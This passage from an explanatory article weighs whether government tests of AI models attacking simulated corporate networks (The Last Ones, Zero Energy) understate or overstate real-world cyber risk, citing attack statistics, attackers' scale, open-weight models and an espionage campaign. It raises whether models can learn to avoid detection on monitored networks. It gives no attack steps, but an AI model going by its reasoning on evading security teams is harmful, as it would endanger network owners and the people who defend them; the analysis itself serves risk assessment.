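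The record of actual attacks is a stronger argument. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April, and an open-weight model had done so too by the summer. If a lack of cheap computing had been the main thing holding criminals back, attacks should have risen sharply. Software makers issued patches at record rates, but Martin reported in September that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. According to Martin, officials were still waiting for one in early November. Criminals may not need AI, since stolen passwords and phishing already work, or the costs that AI hasn't reduced may limit them.

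However, criminals have had only a few months to change their methods, and victims often discover intrusions late or keep them secret. The NCSC has reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which could be the start of the expected increase. That report weakens the argument based on recorded attacks, but it doesn't resolve the doubts about defended networks.

### The case that the tests understate the risk

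In the tests, each model attacks one target, while real attackers can choose among thousands. If a model can take over only 1% of companies, an attacker who uses it on 500 chosen at random has a 99% chance of at least one success. Most companies are also easier to enter than Zero Energy in some respects, because they have employees an attacker can deceive, old equipment, and machines missing years of patches. Witts quotes Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, as saying, "We all have systems we can’t patch".

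Real attackers can also use resources that the models didn't have in the tests. On Zero Energy, the models couldn't go online, phone an employee or ask a person for advice. The Chinese espionage campaign shows what people can achieve with a model that would have failed AISI's tests. Chichester also said that government teams using frontier models were finding weaknesses in their own systems that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. An attacker with a similar model could look for the same weaknesses, but without the teams' access to those systems.

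Test results also go out of date quickly. By the time a company has acted on the Zero Energy results, attackers may have open-weight models as capable as the ones AISI tested, and better scaffolds than AISI used.

The test results seem more likely to carry over to real attacks when the target is a company with weak security and nobody reading its logs. The Last Ones is a fair imitation of such a network, and models that can beat it are already available. An attacker would still have to get in, but on many networks that isn't hard. For an organisation with a well-configured network and a security team that responds day and night, the tests probably overstate the present risk. How much they overstate it depends on whether the models can learn to avoid detection, and AISI has no results on that yet.
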